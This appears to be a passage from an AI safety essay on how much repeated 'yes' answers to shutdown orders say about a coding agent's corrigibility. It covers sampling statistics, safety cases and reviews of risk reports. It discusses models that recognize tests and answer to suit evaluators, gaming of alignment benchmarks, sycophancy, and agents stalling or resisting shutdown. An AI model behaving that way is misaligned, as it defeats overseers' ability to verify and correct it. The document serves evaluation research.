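Some developers let users see the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, which allows an evaluator to detect changes that samples would miss. Suppose the odds in favor of an agent agreeing to an order are 1.2 million to 1 when the head of infrastructure gives it and 400 to 1 when a customer does. Even when the customer gives the order, ten samples would all be yes about 98% of the time, so the agent would look indifferent to authority. From the probabilities, the evaluator would see that the customer's lack of authority had cut the odds by a factor of 3,000, although not by enough to change what the agent does.

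The token probabilities can also show whether the decoder caused the agreement. *D-Models and E-Models* (2026) distinguishes the distribution that a task calls for, the one in the model's token probabilities, and the one in its sampled answers. A shutdown question doesn't call for any particular distribution, but the evaluator can still compare the other two. If the token probabilities split 60–40 and the samples are nearly unanimous, the decoder's settings caused the agreement.

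A high probability for one answer doesn't necessarily mean that a model strongly prefers it. In a test by Jang and colleagues, GPT-4o favored A over B by about 665 to 1 when given no instruction about percentages. When they requested variety by asking it to choose A only 70% of the time, the odds rose to about 2.5 million to 1.

This control needs only one call per prompt, but it works best when the answer is a single word and the model doesn't reason first. The spread of token probabilities also only weakly predicted wrong answers in Liu's tests on factual questions.

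### Why temperature is a weak control

Raising the temperature does little to show whether agreement is superficial, because both explanations predict nearly the same result. For a one-word answer, going from temperature 1 to 2 halves the log-odds of a yes. In the earlier calculation, a homogenized model answered yes 97% of the time and a model with the goal did so 95% of the time. At temperature 2, those rates would fall to 85% and 81%.

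Raising the temperature usually can't restore the base model's mix of answers, because preference fine-tuning adds an amount to the log-odds of each choice, while temperature divides them. Suppose the base model accepts shutdown 40% of the time, which is log-odds of −0.41. If training adds 3.88, the log-odds become 3.47 and acceptance rises to 97%. Dividing 3.47 by any temperature leaves a positive number, so a higher temperature can bring acceptance close to 50% but never back to 40%. Temperature could undo the change only if training had multiplied the log-odds. A bias toward typical text would have that effect among equally useful answers.

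The necessary temperature may also be higher than the developer allows. Jang and colleagues calculate that GPT-4o would need a temperature of about 17 to lower its rate of choosing A to 70% in their test, and the maximum setting is 2. At that setting, the odds of it choosing A would still be about 1,600 to 1. A high temperature also makes every other word in a longer answer less predictable, so a garbled reply about shutdown is not evidence that the model is secretly reluctant to be shut down.

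### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized sampling asks the model for several answers and their probabilities instead of sampling it repeatedly. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) uses a version of the prompt that tells the model to return a set number of responses, estimate the probability of each, and sample them randomly "from the full distribution". The evaluator could use this prompt to ask the coding agent for five possible replies to the shutdown order. The method takes a single call and works on closed models.

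Verbalized sampling often brings out answers that ordinary sampling misses. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name a US state 100 times, it said California 95 times and named only one other state. With verbalized sampling, 100 answers covered 20 states, and California came up five times. It is unclear whether an alternative such as "I would rather finish the job first" shows a real leaning or appears only because the prompt asked for more answers.

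Some results suggest that the alternatives reflect something the model has learned. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o state the whole distribution of people's answers to 100 survey questions. Its stated distributions were on average 0.22 away from the real results, compared with 0.46 when the researchers pooled single answers given in different roles. *BehaviorBench* (2026) also finds that stated distributions tend to match human data better than simulated answers do, although Centaur-70B, a model built to imitate human behavior, ranked second on simulated answers and last on stated ones. Asking for several answers also doesn't always produce opposing ones. Zhang and colleagues gave six models 353 harmful requests, and the models refused an average of 98.2% under ordinary prompting and 97.5% under verbalized sampling. When asked for several replies about starting a forest fire, one model wrote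 several different refusals.

Other results suggest that models construct the alternatives to fit the request. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for lists of 20 random draws, the items appeared in almost perfect proportions overall, but in nearly the same order every time. Its coin flips tended to alternate between heads and tails, which independent draws would not do. When asked for a single draw, the model went back to its usual answer.

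*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* reports a finding that supports the same conclusion. Of the 750 answers it collected with metaphors about time, 132 were menus offering several comparisons. Together, the answers compared time to 37 different things, 26 of which never appeared in an answer that offered just one metaphor. Five of the 15 models wrote most of the menus, so differences between models may explain part of this. But the finding suggests that a menu can include answers that ordinary sampling would rarely or never produce.

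The stated probabilities are even less trustworthy. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that when GPT-4o was asked for up to 100 answers to simple questions, it covered 93% of the valid ones. When it was also asked for probabilities, it covered 87%. For a small Llama model, the two prompts did about equally well. Much of the benefit seems to come from asking for a list. *Sample What You Say* (2026) also points out that restoring diversity is a different task from reproducing a particular distribution.

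Repeating the request doesn't make the probabilities more trustworthy. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to state probabilities for choices such as which of 300 airports a traveler would fly to. Each model's top-ranked choices settled after a few repeats, but Llama models of different sizes rarely agreed on the top five. The stable answers could not all be accurate, so an evaluator who trusted them for their stability would again be reading too much into agreement across samples.

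The surveys also had real respondents to compare with. If the coding agent gives "I refuse" a probability of 0.2, it may be describing how AI systems behave in fiction, how it thinks people expect an AI to answer, or its own leaning, and no survey can settle which. The list is most useful for suggesting further tests. If one of the alternatives is a request to finish copying the current table, the evaluator can write framings in which only one row is left to copy and see whether the agent stalls.

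### A model that recognizes the test

None of these controls can rule out a model that recognizes the test and answers to suit it. Such a model could produce the coherent-goal pattern in the worked example by accepting every authorized order, declining every unauthorized one, and ignoring changes to names and dates. Its token probabilities could also shift in the right direction. The correct answers aren't hard to guess, because they follow from the usual definition of corrigibility. Putting each prompt in a fresh conversation prevents the model from comparing versions, but a single shutdown scenario may be enough for it to recognize the test.

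Adding more changes doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a tenth of the models without the goal would recognize the test and pass it at least as reliably as a model with the goal. Then passing can multiply the odds that a model has the goal by at most ten, whether the evaluator uses 40 changes or 40,000. Homogenized models limit the evidence from repeated yeses in the same way.

An evaluator can make the agent less likely to recognize a test by inserting the orders into recordings of real work, as Biyani and colleagues did, and then compare the results with those from obvious tests. If the agent respects authority only in the obvious tests, it may be answering to suit the evaluator, although the realistic prompts could also be harder to follow. If the results match, the agent may have recognized both kinds of test or neither.

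The agent's written reasoning may help, where it is available. If the agent remarks that the scenario looks like a test, that is a reason to discount the result, though it might have answered the same way without noticing. The lack of such a remark is much weaker evidence that the agent didn't suspect a test, because a model doesn't necessarily write down everything that affects its answer.

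## What may be claimed in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The company with the coding agent could include any of these claims in one, from weakest to strongest:

- When asked this question, with these settings, the agent says it would accept shutdown.
- Across a stated range of situations, the agent fails to stop for an authorized person in at most a stated share of cases.
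- The agent has a coherent goal of remaining correctable by the people authorized to correct it.

The claim about one question needs only independent samples and answer classes fixed in advance. Ten yeses out of ten support a yes-rate of at least 74% with 95% confidence, since a model with a lower rate would give ten yeses less than 5% of the time. A hundred out of a hundred would raise the lower bound to 97%. Published advice on how many samples to draw often concerns this kind of claim. Larsen recommends one sample per request at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and ten when pooling temperatures, to find the most common label for that exact request.

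To support a claim about how an agent responds to stop orders across a range of situations, the evaluator has to define the range, sample situations from it, and observe what the agent does when ordered to stop. Twenty prompts that happened to be easy to write aren't a sample of the orders the agent will receive in deployment.

To claim that an agent has a particular goal, a safety case needs results that would be improbable without that goal, such as those of the relevant-change test, and some reason to think the agent didn't recognize the test. More samples of the same prompts can't replace either. The claim is attractive because it would also cover untested situations, but many safety cases don't need it. If the agent only ever moves databases and its operators can cut the server's power, a well-supported failure rate for database jobs may be enough.

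### What a thousand clean samples support

Suppose the evaluator writes 20 prompts, runs each 50 times, and the agent stops in all 1,000 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be the $p$ that solves

$$(1-p)^{1000}=0.05$$

which is about 0.3%. But runs of the same prompt tend to turn out alike. The earlier formula for the effective number of samples divides the total by what statisticians call the design effect,

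$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of samples per prompt and $\rho$ is the share of the variance that lies between prompts. With $m=50$ and $\rho=0.8$, the design effect is 40.2. The 1,000 runs are then worth about 25 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to about 11%.

Many clean runs can hide a high failure rate if, for example, an agent always stops in 86% of situations but fails to stop 82% of the time in the other 14%. Its overall failure rate is about 11%, and its $\rho$ is about 0.8. A random sample of 20 situations would include none from that 14% about 5% of the time, and running each situation in such a sample 50 times would not reveal any failures.

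The table shows what 1,000 clean runs support when the evaluator spreads them over different numbers of prompts.

| Prompts | Runs of each | Effective samples at ρ = 0.8 | Upper bound | Upper bound counting each prompt once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.2 | 91% | 95% |
| 20 | 50 | 25 | 11% | 14% |
| 100 | 10 | 122 | 2.4% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The evaluator can't estimate $\rho$ from a run without failures, because identical answers leave no variance to divide between and within prompts. A value borrowed from another model or another behavior is an assumption, and the safety case should label it as one. Assuming the worst case, $\rho=1$, is safer. Only the 20 prompts then count, which gives the 14% bound in the last column. Even this bound may be too low. If the 20 prompts are rewordings of four basic scenarios and the agent treats the rewordings alike, the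 bound is 53%.

Larsen correctly bases the confidence intervals for the flip rates on the 876 requests rather than the 17,520 answers each model gave. For Gemma 3 12B, the flip rate was 18.4%, with an interval from 16.0% to 21.1%.

The count shrinks further if the model recognizes some of the prompts as tests. Anthropic audited Claude Mythos 5.2 with tools that read the model's internal activity. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the readings suggested that in 43% of the transcripts the model took the situation for a test and let this shape a real choice. The post objects that Anthropic published little about which way those choices moved. If the coding agent did the same on 9 of the 20 prompts, the other 11 would support an upper bound of 24%.

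### What to report

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra wants evaluators to publish enough of their evidence for readers to reach their own conclusions. For a repeated-sampling check, that means at least the following:

- The answer classes and who or what assigned them. In Larsen's study, 32% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B drew mixed labels when one model graded the answers and 27% when another did.
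- The sampling settings, including the model version, temperature, system prompt and whether the model reasoned first.
- The number of distinct situations, how the evaluator chose them, and the number of samples from each.
- The agreement rate on placebo questions, next to the rate on the real question.
- The results of relevant and irrelevant changes, separately for each fact.
- Any signs that the model recognized the test.

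With these details, the company could report that the agent stopped in all 1,000 runs across 20 situations drawn from last year's database jobs, and that these results support a failure rate below 14% on such jobs. If the agent also chose the same backup server in 96% of placebo runs and obeyed customers as readily as operators, the report should include both results and make no claim about the agent's goals.

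If an evaluator publishes the exact prompts, developers could train on them, deliberately or not. Cotra already finds it hard to tell whether training has taught models to game alignment benchmarks. The evaluator can instead publish the design and the counts, keep some prompts private, and let an outside reviewer inspect the private ones.

### Training that keeps answers varied

The strength of agreement as evidence also depends on how the developer trained the model. In the earlier example, the reference model is evenly split, 55% of raters prefer yes, and $\beta$ is 0.1. If the developer gives variety its own weight, as Slocum and colleagues do, their formula for the optimal model gives these results.

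| Weight on variety | Yes-rate | Chance of ten yeses in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (standard) | 88% | 28% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 4% |
| 1 | 55% | 0.3% |

A slight preference among raters would therefore produce a unanimous result much less often, so unanimity would be better evidence of something else, such as a goal. This assumes that a model with the goal would still accept shutdown reliably. The added variety could also make such a model occasionally answer no, so disagreement would count less against the goal. At a weight of 1, the model reproduces the raters' split, so its answers give information about the raters. Slocum and colleagues got the best results at intermediate weights, because quality fell when they increased variety too much.

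Some methods preserve variety that doesn't help a shutdown check. In *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) wanted agents to keep several ways of completing a task. They rewound successful runs to an intermediate point, had a larger model try other actions from there, and recorded which attempts succeeded. They then trained a small Qwen model to spread its choices over the successful actions and avoid the failures. If the starting model favored one successful action over another by 9 to 1, the training target was 3 to 1. On tests of navigation, puzzles and online shopping, the model solved more tasks, and in more distinct ways, than models trained with DPO or the other methods tested.

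If a developer used this method on shutdown and counted stopping as success, the agent would learn several ways to stop but would still agree to shut down almost every time. Its agreement would be more informative only if training preserved variety between accepting and resisting shutdown, and few developers would want an agent that sometimes resists for that purpose.

### Training aimed at consistency

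*Position* argues for training models to be consistent, which could make agreement across repeated samples weaker evidence about their goals. Standard training scores each answer separately, so it can miss faults that appear only when someone compares answers. For example, a model that agrees with whatever opinion the user expresses may give each user a sensible-looking answer but contradict itself between users. *Position* proposes sampling answers to related prompts together and scoring them as a set, with 0 for consistent answers and −1 for inconsistent ones. An answer should stay the same if only the user's opinion changes, but if the model learns a new fact, its answers to related questions should change to match.

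The case for this is reasonable because judging whether two answers conflict is usually easier than writing a good answer, and often requires no answer key. The paper warns that a model could score high by giving overcautious answers that never contradict one another. It suggests combining the score with ordinary training for helpfulness, and doesn't call for perfect consistency. It also lists existing methods for training models to ignore misleading cues, published in 2025 and 2026 by Chua, Irpan, Imran and their colleagues.

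For a repeated-sampling check, the difficulty lies in the score itself. Take a shutdown question in two equivalent wordings, and suppose the model says yes to each with probability $p$. The average score is

$$-2p(1-p)=C-1$$

where $C$ is the collision probability. The score is −0.48 at a yes-rate of 60%, −0.06 at 97%, and 0 only if the model always says yes or always says no. A model that already treats both wordings identically can therefore still raise its score by becoming unanimous. Taken alone, this form of consistency training rewards output homogenization directly, and it does so across framings as well as within them. Other parts of the training may counteract this, and a score that compared the two yes-rates, not two sampled answers, would not create the pressure at all.

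After such training, a yes under every framing would be weak evidence of a goal, because models without the goal would have learned to say yes too. The relevant-change test could become less informative in the same way if the training examples included orders from people without authority. Developers may still have good reason to include such orders, because an agent that ignores them is safer. The training would also make it easier to demonstrate a low failure rate across a range of situations, but harder to infer why the agent behaves as it does. An evaluator should ask which kinds of change the developer trained on and test others.

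Consistency training could also make some answers more informative. *Position* discusses training a model's descriptions of itself to match its behavior. If this worked for questions about shutdown, the answer "I would accept it" would be better evidence of what the agent does, at least in situations like those in training. But consistency training can reinforce bad behavior as well as good. The paper cites a 2026 result by Africa and Mani that it can amplify sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in models set up for studying it.

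### How an outside reviewer weighed such evidence

In its detailed safety argument about misalignment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that severe misalignment that is pervasive and unknown to the company is "very unlikely". Four subclaims support this claim, drawing on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to be adversarial, the way the company trained the current models, and its alignment assessment. A repeated-sampling check would belong in the alignment assessment.

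Anthropic rates two of the four conclusions "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger overall rating depends on combining them. Combining them supports a stronger rating only to the extent that they could not all be wrong for the same reason. If the company tested its earlier models much as it tested its current ones, a blind spot in the tests would weaken both the past experience and the current assessment. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than it believes, and that misalignment limited to certain contexts may be harder to find than it expects.

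Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. They could therefore accept the conclusion without accepting much of the evidence about the models' dispositions. The company with the coding agent could likewise base its case mainly on the agent's lack of access to the off switch and treat the agent's yes answers as minor support.

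Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, but made no redactions.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak. It relied partly on the weeks in which people had already used the model without a major incident. Such a record covers far more situations than a test suite, all from real use. But it includes only incidents that somebody noticed, and a deployed agent may go weeks without receiving a shutdown order it has any reason to resist.
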